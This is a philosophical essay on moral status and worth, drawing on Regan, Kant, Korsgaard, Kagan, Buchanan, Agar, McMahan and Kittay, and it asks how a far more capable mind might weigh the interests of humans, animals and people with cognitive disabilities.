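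On this account, inherent value does not come in degrees. A genius and a child with a severe intellectual disability have it equally, as do a surgeon and a fruit seller. A far more capable mind would have exactly as much as we do, and so would a dog, so no mind could regard another's inherent value as negligible compared with its own. This is the most favourable of the four accounts for a less capable mind, provided that it qualifies for inherent value at all.

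The weak point in Regan's argument is the step from having memory, expectation and desire to having equal value. These capacities come in degrees, and some animals have much more of them than others. Why should a being with more of what gives it value not have more value? Regan replies that any ground for ranking animals lower, such as their lack of reason, would also rank some human beings lower. He adds that we must believe in equal inherent value to avoid preparing the way for slavery or sexual discrimination. But that only gives us a reason to hope that everyone is equal, without explaining what makes them so.

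Regan's better support comes from his example of Aunt Bea. We are sure that killing her would be wrong, and her inherent value would explain why. But a weaker theory can explain it just as well, without implying that Aunt Bea and a mouse are equals. In *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, Warren holds that every sentient animal has rights, but that most animals' rights are easier to override than a person's.

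### Rational nature

Kant based dignity on rational nature. If that is the capacity that gives a mind worth, a dog has no such worth. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, quotes a passage in which he writes that having the idea "I" raises man "infinitely above all the other beings living on earth". He classes irrational animals as things and says we may dispose of them as we please.

Korsgaard's lecture *Fellow Creatures* (2004) interprets Kant's argument that rational beings have this dignity. On her reading, the argument starts from the claim that objects have no value until someone takes an interest in them. When a woman decides after reflection to learn the cello, she thinks that other people should let her practise, and perhaps help her, because she has chosen to learn. She is treating her own choice as a source of value. She must then grant the same standing to everyone else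 who can choose in this way, which is what it means to treat them as ends in themselves.

Kant gave no extra dignity to people who reason better. So on his view, if a far greater mind is rational, and we are too, it has to treat us as ends in ourselves. But the greater mind might look at our reasoning as Kant looked at the behaviour of dogs. We could reply that it was mistaken, since we do ask whether our reasons are good ones and sometimes change our minds. That reply would be much weaker if the greater mind had some further capacity, as far beyond reason as reason is beyond instinct. It could then write about us what Kant wrote about animals, and we would not understand what we lacked.

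Kant thought we should be kind to animals, but that we owe this to ourselves rather than to them. His reason was that cruelty to dogs makes people crueller to one another. *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022), a summary of Korsgaard's book on animals, argues that this explanation is incoherent. If animals are enough like us to be victims of cruelty, then whatever makes it wrong to be cruel to people also makes it wrong to be cruel to animals. Kant's explanation also depends on a fact about human psychology. A being that could be cruel to dogs without becoming crueller to its equals would have no reason of this kind to stop, and a far more capable mind may well be such a being.

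In an early chapter of *Animal Rights*, Rowlands (2009) discusses how humans could argue morally with aliens. Humans would be unwise to rest their whole case on being rational, since the aliens might have a higher standard for what counts as rational. It would be safer to appeal to something that doesn't depend on matching the aliens' abilities, such as the fact that things can go badly for us.

### Having a good that matters to oneself

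Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, draws the line here. She argues that we regard ourselves as ends in two ways, as lawmakers whose choices have authority over other people and as creatures whose good is worth pursuing. A dog cannot make laws for anyone. But when the shepherd takes a pill for his bad back, he thinks relief is worth having simply because the pain is bad for him, not because he is a lawmaker. If that is enough to make his relief worth having, it must be enough for the dog's. Sebo (2019), in a review of the book, describes humans on this view as "active ends" and animals as "passive ends", who have rights under the moral law without helping to make it.

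Korsgaard draws on Aristotle to explain what it is to have a good. A whetstone is good for a knife because it keeps the knife able to cut, but the knife has no point of view from which this could matter. Living things work to stay alive and reproduce, and rain is good for a plant in much the same sense as a whetstone is good for a knife. An animal, however, is aware of what helps or harms it, and acts to get the one and avoid the other. Korsgaard thinks this is how value came into the world. Her criterion therefore covers all sentient beings, as Bentham's does, but she thinks a creature's good is to live and function well as the kind of creature it is. Pleasure is only part of that good, and one of the ways the creature perceives it.

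Korsgaard holds that value is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone, and she applies this to importance too. If a man says that human beings are more important than dogs, she asks to whom. They are no doubt more important to him, but the dog has its own concerns. Korsgaard recalls that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski once asked whether it would matter if human beings were more important to God. Korsgaard thought that this alone would not make them more important absolutely. Her answer applies to any far greater mind that cares more for itself than for us. To show that its good mattered more absolutely, it would have to show that its good mattered more even from our point of view. She thinks such a claim could be plausible only to someone who believes that the whole world exists for the sake of one kind of being.

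Tethering is also a reply to the replaceability argument, since a new dog's happiness is good for the new dog and doesn't compensate the old one. The drawback is that we can't add up what is good for different creatures, because the total may not be good for anyone. Korsgaard accepts that we then can't say which of two outcomes is better if the benefits go to different individuals. Suppose the shepherd has one painkiller and two dogs, one with a slight ache and one in agony. He should surely give it to the dog in agony, but he can't say that this makes the outcome better overall. He needs another justification, perhaps that this dog's claim on him is stronger.

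Korsgaard doesn't rank creatures, but she thinks they differ in how much of a self they have. A beaten dog often becomes fearful or aggressive, even if it remembers no particular beating, and a well-treated dog grows confident. The more an animal's experiences build up like this, the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life, not just good and bad moments. An animal with little continuing self may lose less when it dies. Korsgaard is less sure about pain, and points out that a dog can't console itself with the thought that the pain will soon be over.

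If a far more capable mind remembered thousands of years and had friendships and projects on that scale, it might lose more by dying than any human would. In a fire, such a mind might have good reason to rescue one of its own kind before a human. But on Korsgaard's view, the reason would be that the other mind had more to lose, and she denies that this justifies any general preference for its interests over ours.

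### Minds that reason but do not feel

All of these candidates except Kant's involve feeling, and human beings both reason and feel. To find out which gives a mind its worth, philosophers have imagined beings who do only one. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, compares several such cases. David Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. They still want to advance science, help their neighbours and perhaps raise families. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one. David DeGrazia imagines angels who also have no feelings and who do certain things only because they are right. In his view they have nothing at stake, because they don't care whether they succeed.

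Shepherd finds both judgments somewhat compelling, so he asks what might explain each. DeGrazia's is easy to explain, because the badness of pain lies in how it feels. It also fits the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must be able to attract or engage them. Chalmers's is harder to explain, because it requires finding worth in consciousness without feeling. Andrew Lee imagines a creature that only ever experiences slight brightness. Lee and Shepherd both think that a world containing this creature would be no better than one without consciousness. It is hard to see how adding sounds and shapes would make the world better if the creature were equally indifferent to them.

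Perhaps Vulcans matter because they have goals. Jonathan Birch suggests that a rational being who endorses its own projects has interests that matter morally, and that consciousness adds something because the being registers its successes and failures in experience. Shepherd asks why the being has to register them consciously. A philosophical zombie, an imagined being that works exactly as a human does but has no experience, would also notice that its project had failed and change its plans.

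Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot when its mother begs him to let her child go. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to continue, even if neither robot can feel anything, because they have plans and hopes for their lives. Uriah Kriegel replies that words like "desperately" and "begs" lead us to imagine feelings that the story says are absent. Without them, he says, the scientist is rearranging metal plates. Kagan also says, as quoted in BioEdge (2025), that it is hard to find anything except intuition to support drawing the moral line at sentience. Shepherd is tempted to side with Kagan. He thinks that a being who knows what is valuable and plans accordingly deserves a chance to carry out those plans, although he does not claim that such a being has any welfare.

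None of this counts against the argument from sentience, which requires only that feeling be enough for worth. Something else could be enough too. The argument from rational nature, however, fails if DeGrazia is right about the angels. Kriegel's point about the robots seems good, and the example would persuade fewer people if the mother simply stated that her plans included a child. Whether a mind can have worth without feeling makes little practical difference for dogs and human beings, because they feel. It would matter a great deal for a less capable mind that made plans and felt nothing, and Shepherd thinks AI may one day give us such a mind.

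### Does worth depend on the valuer's feelings?

A follower of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, might reject the third step, that the valuer's capability makes no difference to what it is fitting to value. On a simple Humean view, things have value because of how the valuer feels about them. The sheepdog then has worth for the shepherd, who loves her, but none for a neighbour who doesn't. Likewise, a far more capable mind that felt nothing for us would not be overlooking anything. One reader of Singer's chapter takes this view of the universe of flourishing people. He says that someone who would rather have an empty universe has strange preferences but isn't wrong, because there is no value apart from preferences.

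Regan describes what follows from this when the people with power make the rules. They will protect pets, whales and baby seals, because many people are fond of them, but will give laboratory rats almost no protection. By the same reasoning, apartheid would not have been wrong if few white South Africans had minded it. Regan is criticizing a crude form of social contract theory, but his point applies equally to the simple Humean view.

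A more careful Humean would appeal to the feelings people would have if they were well informed and impartial. This handles the case of apartheid, since its supporters were neither. It also restores the third step among human beings, because the same standard would then apply to a clever person and a slow one. But the standard comes from human feelings, and a differently built mind might be perfectly informed and impartial and still feel nothing for us. It is not clear why human feelings should then have any authority over it.

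Someone can agree with Hume that there would be no value without valuers and still avoid this result, because the less capable mind is a valuer too. The dog cares about her bed and her sore hip, whatever the shepherd or anyone cleverer feels about them, and this is what tethering means in her case. But it shows only that some things are good or bad for the dog. Korsgaard admits that it is "a tall order" to show that everyone else has reason to regard the dog's good as worth pursuing.

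She tries to show this with her argument about passive ends. If a far greater mind pursues its own good, and its only ground for doing so is that things can be good or bad for it, then it has to admit that the same is true of us. An egoist could reply that he pursues his good because it is his, and makes no claim about anyone else's. The argument may not apply to a mind like a Vulcan's, which has goals but might not think of itself as having a good.

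In Korsgaard's account, feeling also helps human beings reach the conclusion. *Fellow Creatures*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes her as crediting "the empathy that enables us to grasp that other creatures are important to themselves". We then use reason to conclude that they are ends in themselves. A mind without empathy might learn by observation that the dog's hip matters to her, much as a vet can diagnose a pain he has never had. It would then know the fact from which Korsgaard's argument begins, which is true whether or not that mind feels anything for the dog.

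## Whether the more capable mind counts for more

Suppose the shepherd, his three children and the old sheepdog are in a small, sinking boat, and all will drown unless one goes overboard. The shepherd puts the dog over the side, and nearly everyone, including most defenders of animals, would agree that he should. He can do this and still value her for her own sake. He may grieve for her for years, because her death mattered to him in its own right, even though he judged that a child's death would be worse.

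One mind can value another for its own sake and still sacrifice it. Moral standing entitles a being to have its interests weighed, but other interests can outweigh them. If a far more capable mind valued us as a shepherd values his dog, it might still sacrifice us to save others.

The shepherd could give two reasons for his choice. He might say the dog has less to lose, because she has perhaps a year to live and the children have decades. Or he might say her losses count for less than a child's even when they are equally large. Only the second reason implies that she has a lower moral status than the children.

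### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan gives the best-known recent defence of ranking in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He holds a hierarchical view, on which people have a higher moral status than animals, and some animals have a higher status than others. His opponents, whom he calls unitarians, hold, as Singer does, that equal harms count equally because all beings with moral standing have the same status.

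Kagan's argument has two premises. The features that give a being moral standing, such as being able to feel or to act on preferences, come in degrees. And unless something prevents it, we should expect a being with more of these features to count for more. It follows that a dog counts for more than a fish, and a person for more than a dog. Kagan does not think this excuses what people do to animals, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He thinks animals count for less than people but for far more than people usually admit.

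A unitarian will question the second premise. Having more of what qualifies you for something does not always entitle you to more of that thing. Age qualifies people to vote, for example, but a sixty-year-old doesn't get more votes than a twenty-year-old. Kagan calls the premise only a presumption, and he supports it by arguing that unitarianism has absurd results.

Kagan's main example is about how to distribute benefits. Many people think that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Even a mouse that lives well for a mouse probably has much less well-being than most humans. If mice have the same status as people, they are among the worst-off members of society, and we should be spending much of our money on them. Kagan argues that other common principles of fair distribution, including equality, lead to the same result. He rejects equal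 status because he doesn't want to give up all of these principles.

Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, reply that a prioritarian need not favour the mouse. Suppose we can spend ten dollars on a malaria net for a person or on cheese for a mouse. The person may gain so much more from the net that this outweighs the priority the mouse gets for being worse off. They admit that this depends on how much priority the worse off should get, but add that we don't know how to improve a mouse's life very much, and that the cheese might disturb its habitat.

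*Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) questions our sense that large transfers of wealth to animals would be absurd. An emperor of ancient China would have thought it equally absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Powerful people tend to mistake what suits them for what is right, and they often see the error only because the powerless protest or rebel, which mice cannot do. Ouyang concludes that we shouldn't trust our reaction much, but grants that this doesn't prove we owe mice such transfers.

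The same bias could work against us. A mind that had lived contentedly for thousands of years might find it absurd to spend most of its resources on human beings, who are much worse off. If it accepted Kagan's argument, it could conclude that we have a lower status.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also object that the hierarchical view counts the same capacities twice. A person usually has more to lose than a mouse because she can have deeper friendships and know more. Kagan counts this larger loss, then gives it extra weight because the person has the capacities that made it larger. Sometimes those capacities seem irrelevant to the harm. Suppose a villain makes us choose whether a human or an animal will suffer a fixed amount of pain, which the victim will immediately forget. It is hard to see why the human's ability to appreciate fine art should matter here, though Kagan can insist that it makes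 a difference who feels the pain.

### Clever people and forgetful people

The hierarchical view also seems to rank humans against one another. If status rises with mental capacity, a woman with an excellent memory should count for slightly more than her forgetful brother. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. It doesn't trouble him much, because the differences among ordinary adults are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, and we could ignore them in practice. But he knows that many people will reject even a tiny difference in status.

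Kagan has another answer for them, which he calls practical realism. Moral rules have to suit the agents who will follow them, and human beings are bad at measuring one another's minds. If our rules had a hundred levels of status, we would constantly put individuals on the wrong one. Kagan therefore expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels at most. He tentatively puts persons on the top level, followed by great apes, whales, dolphins and squid, then dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits and cows, then fish and reptiles, and finally insects. Small differences in ability within a level would not affect status, so the woman and her brother would be equals. Their equality would be real, because on Kagan's view the best rules determine what status each of them has.

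We would normally place an animal by its species, but Kagan allows exceptions. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a dog that wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, it should have the status of a person. (Human beings with radical cognitive limitation are a harder case, which the next section takes up.)

Ouyang objects that on this account the number of levels depends on who is judging. He imagines an alien who can reliably distinguish more than 100,000 levels of status. The alien tells a man called Luka that his friend Peter ranks above him, at 1.1 to Luka's 1. Luka can't detect any difference and thinks they are equal. Suppose a doctor can save only one of them, and Luka's remaining life would contain slightly more good, 1.05 units to Peter's 1. If the two men are equal, as Luka thinks, the doctor should save Luka. On the alien's ranking, Peter's life is worth 1 ×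 1.1 = 1.1 and Luka's is worth 1.05 × 1 = 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. If practical realism makes both sets of levels true, then both answers are right, which Ouyang finds incredible.

Someone who thinks moral rules are justified by their results might accept this, since different rules could work best for different agents. But human equality would then depend on our being bad at judging minds, and a far more capable mind might be very good at it. Kagan's broad levels keep a forgetful man's neighbours from counting him for less, but they would not constrain a mind that could measure exactly how forgetful he was.

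Kagan also accepts that there could be beings with a higher status than ours, and says we might need to add a few levels for them. He thinks the possibility is humbling but shouldn't bother us. In his book he points out that such beings would still have strong duties to us.

### Buchanan's threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan offers human beings more security in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He defends a threshold view, on which everyone who has enough of a certain capacity has the same moral status. That capacity is the ability to act on reasons and take part in mutual accountability, which means giving others reasons for what we do and expecting reasons from them. Anyone who can do this is a person, and doing it better does not make someone more of a person. If science greatly improved a man's reasoning, Buchanan says, the result would be "an enhanced person, not a new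 kind of being".

Buchanan also thinks that persons are inviolable, so we may not sacrifice one simply because others would gain more than that person would lose. He doubts that there is a higher status than this, because nobody has explained what it would be like or what a being would need to have it. But he adds that we should not confuse "a failure of imagination" with proof that the idea makes no sense.

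If Buchanan is right, a far greater mind could not count for more than we do, because all who can give reasons and ask for them have the same moral status, and there is no higher threshold. His view gives the sheepdog much less protection. She can't give reasons or ask for them, so on his view the shepherd may sacrifice her if enough good will come of it.

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, questions whether there is only one threshold of moral status. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no further improvement affects status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal while both are far from ready for the advanced class. All the people we know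 could be in the moral equivalent of the intermediate class. We would expect them to have equal status under either kind of threshold, so their equality doesn't show which kind personhood is.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, answers the objection that nothing could rank above an inviolable being by arguing that few people really believe in complete inviolability. Most would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to stop the murder of a great many others. Suppose at least a thousand must be saved to justify the killing. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He finds it plausible that we could kill one ordinary person to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that saving a thousand ordinary people would not justify killing one supra-person.

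But McMahan's supra-persons also live longer than we do and are capable of much greater well-being. A unitarian could therefore agree that fewer of them would be enough, because each would lose more by dying. To show that supra-persons have a higher status, McMahan would need a case in which they and we would lose the same amount.

### Are we to them as dogs are to us?

David DeGrazia, who imagined the angels without feelings, argues against Buchanan by comparing us with dogs. He describes a population in 2145 that genetic changes have made far more capable. These "post-persons" typically speak ten or twelve languages, reason well under stress, hardly ever yield to temptation, and are impartial whenever they should be. Some of them come to think that they alone are inviolable, and that they may sacrifice ordinary people when the benefits are large enough.

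Buchanan can reply that ordinary people are accountable too, even if they are less reliable. But DeGrazia points out that a dog is also slightly accountable, since a well-trained one can be expected to come when called and not to bite the family's friends. If we say that this is too little accountability for full status, post-persons can say the same about ours. DeGrazia concludes that anyone who bases higher status on respect for persons, and so ranks persons above animals, should accept another level of status above persons.

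As an alternative, DeGrazia considers giving up levels of moral status altogether. On an interest-based view like Singer's, any difference in how we should treat two beings depends on their interests, abilities and circumstances. The shepherd can still put the dog overboard rather than a child, because the child would lose more by dying. DeGrazia leans towards this view, though he is not certain of it. It implies that post-persons would not have a higher moral status than us, but we would also have to stop claiming a higher status than dogs.

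Buchanan has a better reply than DeGrazia allows. A trained dog obeys a rule but cannot ask whether the rule is fair. A human who wronged a post-person could understand the complaint and apologise, and a human wronged by a post-person could demand an explanation and judge whether it was any good. We could be much worse at this than the post-persons and still take part in these exchanges, which the dog never does. The reply fails only if we could not follow their reasons at all, like a dog that can tell someone is angry but not why.

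### Three routes to a higher status

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might count for more than we do. The simplest is to have much more of something that already matters in us, such as happiness, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship and work. An egalitarian can reply that we don't apply this rule to one another. A moody man who feels great joy and great misery has no stronger claim on us than his placid sister, and an unusually rational or creative person has no stronger claim than anyone else. Plausibly, everyone above some sufficient level is equal, in which case a superhuman being would be our equal too.

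Schwitzgebel raises two possible objections to this reply. The being might have so much more of the relevant quality that it differed from us in kind, as DeGrazia's post-persons believe they do. Or it might have the same status as a human being but usually have more at stake, so we would still have to put it first. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar problem for three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They say all three books endorse principles that support giving human interests a far lower priority, but play down how radical the results could be.

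A being might instead have a capacity that we lack and cannot imagine. A sea turtle will never understand cryptocurrency, and some things may be equally far beyond us. If turtles count because they can feel, and humans count for more because they can also follow moral rules, then a being with some further capacity might count for more than we do. Someone who thinks that only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can rule this out, but someone who already accepts two grounds of status has little reason to think that humans have every capacity that confers it.

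Agar argues that there is probably a capacity that would give its holders a higher moral status than ours, and that we should not expect to be able to describe it. Anyone who understands Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete can write out its main steps. Similarly, if we understood a higher form of moral reasoning, we could do some of it ourselves and would already have the status that goes with it. So our inability to say what a higher status depends on is not evidence that there isn't one.

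Agar infers that there is a moral status above persons from the statuses we know. Rocks have a moral status of zero, sheep have some, and persons have more. He reasons that if there are three levels from rocks to persons, there is probably at least one more in the limitless range above us. Agar admits that three cases are few, but he points out that people who search for intelligent life on other planets reason from only one, Earth.

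A more serious weakness is that humans worked out all three levels and put themselves at the top. Agar thinks we should defer to cleverer beings about status, provided only that they are sincere, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But unlike the mathematicians, who gain nothing from that result, a greater mind might gain a great deal from outranking us. Requiring sincerity may not guard against this self-interest, since Ouyang's emperors were probably sincere too.

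Schwitzgebel's remaining route depends on how persons are counted, not on whether some are better than others. Some future AI persons, if there are any, might be hard to count. He imagines one that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. If each person deserves equal consideration, it is unclear whether this one should get one share, a hundred, or something in between. It might deserve more consideration than one human being even though none of its copies deserved more than anyone else. If each copy got its own share, the AI would also have a reason to split just before the shares were assigned.

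### Would it be wrong to create them?

Agar thinks that post-persons are possible but that we should not create them. He assumes that they would act morally, but fears that morality would allow them to do ordinary people a great deal of harm.

Agar begins with the sacrifices that people already accept. We might let a few power-station workers die to save a town from a failing reactor. But we would not perform lethal experiments on people, even for a great medical benefit, though we do perform them on monkeys. Agar offers two explanations of why persons are exempt from such experiments. They may be exempt because they can reason, which would still be true if there were post-persons, beings of higher moral status than persons. Or they may be exempt because nobody has a higher status, in which case they would lose the exemption when the first post-person arrived. He prefers the second explanation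 because he thinks beings of higher status may generally use those of lower status for their benefit. His examples are feeding carrots to rabbits and testing treatments on rhesus monkeys.

Agar also does not expect post-persons to compensate us for any harm they do to us. Researchers have used monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would give an expensive new treatment to a monkey while human patients were still waiting for it. Since we have no duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that we should avoid the risk. A unitarian would reject his earlier premise that we may use monkeys in this way.

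Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but not that it would be wrong to create them. He points out that monkeys are badly off partly because people mistreat them. If post-persons would never mistreat us, we should compare ourselves with monkeys in a world where people treated them only as morality allows. Morality might require people to compensate those monkeys generously, which might leave them no worse off than if there were no people. This reply is good because Agar's evidence shows how people treat monkeys rather than how they are entitled to treat them.

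Douglas also argues that harms could be worth it even without compensation. He asks us to imagine a world with all the present animals but no people. A godlike observer must decide whether to add people, whose lives will often be rich and fulfilling but who will make life worse for the other animals. It is not obvious that the observer should refuse. Similarly, the value of post-persons' own lives might outweigh the harm to us. Any post-persons who began as ordinary people would also benefit from the change. In another paper, Douglas (2013) adds that ordinary people might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm, but that this immunity need not be worse distributed overall.

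The observer's case may not apply to ours. On a view like Buchanan's, animals may be made worse off when others will gain enough, so the observer can add up the gains and losses. People who create post-persons would risk harming other people. Nobody outranks those people at that point, and their claim not to be made worse off for the benefit of others is as strong as anyone's can be. Someone who accepts the threshold view can therefore allow the observer to create people and still forbid people to create post-persons.

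### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on status. A flood threatens a human being and a superior being, and a rescuer can help only one of them. Without help, the human will suffer a harm of 10 and the superior being a harm of 3. Unitarians compare these harms directly. On one simple version of the hierarchical view, we first multiply each harm by the sufferer's status, which is 1 for the human.

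| Status of the superior being | Human's weighted harm | Superior being's weighted harm | Whom to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10 | 3 | The human |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | The human |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | The superior being |

The rescuer should help the superior being first only if its status is above 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, which is enough to outweigh the human's greater loss. The human's harm counts as 10 in every row, and it counts for his own sake, even in the row where the rescuer should help the superior being first. If the two had equal status, the rescuer should still help the superior being first if it stood to suffer a harm of 12.

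Now suppose there is no flood, and the only way to spare the superior being its harm of 3 is to inflict a harm of 10 on the human, perhaps by taking one of his organs. If the superior being's status is 5 and only totals matter, someone should still take the organ, because the superior being's harm counts as 15 (3 times 5) and the human's counts as 10.

A right against being sacrificed would change this. Suppose the right gives way only when the weighted harm prevented is at least a hundred times the harm inflicted, which here means 1,000. Sparing one superior being prevents only 15, so the human keeps his organ. Taking it would be justified only if it spared at least 67 superior beings a harm of 3 each, or 334 if the weights were equal. If the right were absolute, no number would be enough. But neither version of the right would have helped him in the flood, because a rescuer who saves someone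 else first isn't using him for anything.

The right might depend on rank. Kagan thinks beings with lower status may have weaker rights. If the superior being's status, which is five times the human's, meant that the human's right gave way at twenty times the harm instead of a hundred, then 14 superior beings would be enough to justify taking the organ. On Buchanan's view, the human would keep his full right whoever else existed. If Agar's preferred explanation is correct, the human would lose his exemption when the first superior being arrived, and 15 against 10 might then be enough.

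## Worth that rests on membership or relationship

On Buchanan's view, the shepherd may sacrifice his dog if enough good will come of it, because the dog cannot give reasons or ask for them. Some human beings cannot do this either, because their minds stay at about an infant's level for life. Yet almost nobody thinks we may treat them as we treat dogs. If this common view is right, something other than a being's own abilities can give it a high moral status. Perhaps a person with such a disability counts because she is one of us, or because she is somebody's daughter. A mind that surpassed us in every ability might then have a similar reason to value us.

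McMahan coined the term "radically cognitively limited" for human beings who are conscious but whose mental capacities and potential have, from birth, been no higher than those of animals such as chimpanzees. Most people with intellectual disabilities are not in this group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that few philosophers would deny full moral status to people with mild or moderate disabilities, and that some critics find any comparison with animals unnecessary and offensive.

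### The argument from marginal cases

Most people think they may own, neuter and eat animals, but not other human beings. Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, observe that people generally justify this by appealing to human reason. The argument from marginal cases attacks that justification:

1. If mental capacities gave every human being a higher moral status than any animal, every human being would have capacities that no animal has.
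2. Some human beings have no greater mental capacities than some animals do.
3. So mental capacities do not give every human being a higher moral status than any animal.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can raise the status of animals, lower the status of these human beings, or look for another basis for human status. Some philosophers dislike the word "marginal" because it makes a capable adult the standard case and puts infants and disabled people at the edge.

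The philosophers who introduced the argument wanted to help animals. As McMahan explains, they took it as settled that we may not sacrifice people with radical cognitive limitation, and asked how anyone who believed this could be so complacent about harming animals. Most people think a surgeon may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human adult, but nobody suggests killing a human being with lower capacities than the chimpanzee's, even to save several others. McMahan thinks nobody has reconciled these two beliefs.

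At a conference, someone asked McMahan what his work on this subject could achieve except to promote an "ethics of exclusion". He acknowledges that his questions can be painful for relatives and for people with milder disabilities, and that they could lead to worse treatment of people who have often been neglected and abused. In Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a speaker at a 2008 conference described finally coming "face-to-face" with people who treat cognitive capacity as a measure of moral status, Singer and McMahan. The speaker credited Singer with staying through two days of sessions in a largely hostile environment.

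Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, disputes the second premise. Asked whether there are humans with the cognition of an animal, she replies, "Again, I do not know what that means." She points out that some people with severe limitations clearly appreciate music. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, answers that the human brain develops gradually. A seven-month fetus has lower capacities than an adult chimpanzee, and within a few years the child has higher ones. A genetic defect or an injury could stop that development at any point, so some people's minds have very likely stopped at or below a chimpanzee's level. He adds that if no animal appreciates music, a person who does may fall outside his category, but we would still have to ask whether this ability affects moral status.

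McMahan's argument suggests that such people probably exist, but it gives no way to recognise them. Relatives and professionals report learning more about the moods and wishes of someone who first seemed unresponsive as they spend more time with her. Treating her as someone who may respond can also help her to develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that we might presume full moral status in every human being, perhaps regardless of any evidence against it. Its entry acknowledges that this looks grudging, because better tests would remove much of the reason for the presumption. A far more capable mind might already have such tests, and so have less reason to rely on the presumption.

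### Why McMahan rejects species membership

McMahan asks his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than to kill a squirrel. They mention self-consciousness, planning, language and knowing right from wrong. He can't remember any student saying "because we are human". He agrees that our higher status comes from our mental capacities. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, he defends a view he calls "moral individualism", on which how we should treat someone depends on her own characteristics, not on those of a group she belongs to.

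Other philosophers base a being's worth on what is normal for its species. Thomas Scanlon says we must be able to justify our actions to any being of a kind that normally can respond to reasons. McMahan finds it mysterious that the nature of some individuals should determine how we ought to treat others who lack that nature. He also doubts that a species has a fixed norm, since early humans may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, and future humans may have much better minds than we do. He raises this doubt against the idea that people with radical cognitive limitation are unfortunate by the standard of their species, but it applies equally to the view that their status derives from that standard.

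Someone could drop the norm and appeal instead to kinship among human beings, as in talk of the human family. McMahan replies that being human matters less to us than even belonging to a nation. He argues that it does not distinguish us from anyone we meet, so we take little pride in it, and nobody's sense of who he is depends on being a human rather than a rabbit.

McMahan also suspects that people believe in equal status less firmly than they think. If people with radical cognitive limitation are our equals but cannot have many of the goods of human life, anyone who gives priority to the worse off should want to spend a disproportionate amount on them. He knows of no one who argues for this. But people may fail to argue for it only because they neglect this group, just as Ouyang's emperor did not argue for giving his wealth to ordinary people.

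McMahan proposes a more modest kind of equality, in which people with radical cognitive limitation should do as well relative to what their own nature allows as the rest of us do relative to ours. He recognizes that this would apply to animals too.

McMahan's view seems to permit things almost everyone would find abhorrent, such as harmful experiments on these human beings whenever we permit them on animals with similar minds. He wants to narrow the difference mainly by treating animals better, but that would still leave these human beings with a lower status than the rest of us. Simo Vehmas and Benjamin Curtis reply that we are more certain of human equality than of any argument against it. Other philosophers answer that even firm convictions need scrutiny, particularly when they conflict with other beliefs.

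Kagan, whose hierarchical view faces the same problem, suggests that what someone *could* have been may matter. A person whose brain failed to develop might easily have had the usual human capacities, whereas a dog could have had them only if the world had been very different. DeGrazia asks why bad luck should give anyone a higher status, which then looks like compensation for narrowly missing the usual capacities.

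### "Some mother's child"

Kittay argues that a person's worth can come from her relations to other people as well as from her own abilities. She says we are all "some mother's child" and deserve to be treated that way. A mother cannot protect a disabled son alone. She needs doctors and teachers who think he is worth their trouble, and someone has to look after him when she dies. So, in Kittay's view, properly respecting the mother's relation to her son requires recognising his worth.

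McMahan agrees that the tie between parent and child is a basic source of moral reasons, but he thinks it gives those reasons to the parent. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he holds that close relatives must treat the son as a full moral equal, and that other people must respect this duty but need not share it. For example, a neighbour must not stop the mother from caring for her son, but he need not regard the son as she does.

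This seems to give the mother less than she is asking for, because she wants the neighbour to see that her son matters, not just to be considerate about her feelings. It also makes the son's position precarious, because if his relatives die or abandon him, strangers no longer have a family duty to respect. Kittay can reply that an orphan is still some mother's child, but then other people's reason is the bare fact that he had a mother, rather than her care for him.

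Kittay also has to avoid making the son valuable only for his mother's sake. If the neighbour is kind to the son purely out of respect for her, he is treating him much as he might treat her favourite vase. To value the son for his own sake, the neighbour would have to think that the relationship gives the son himself worth.

### Worth that a community confers

In *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, Vehmas and Curtis (2017) say they think most people with profound intellectual disabilities are persons in their own right. For those who may not be, they propose that the human community confers worth by accepting them as members. (Some theories of love make a similar claim about the worth of a beloved.) On their view, this worth comes from outside the individual but belongs to her, and everyone has to recognise it.

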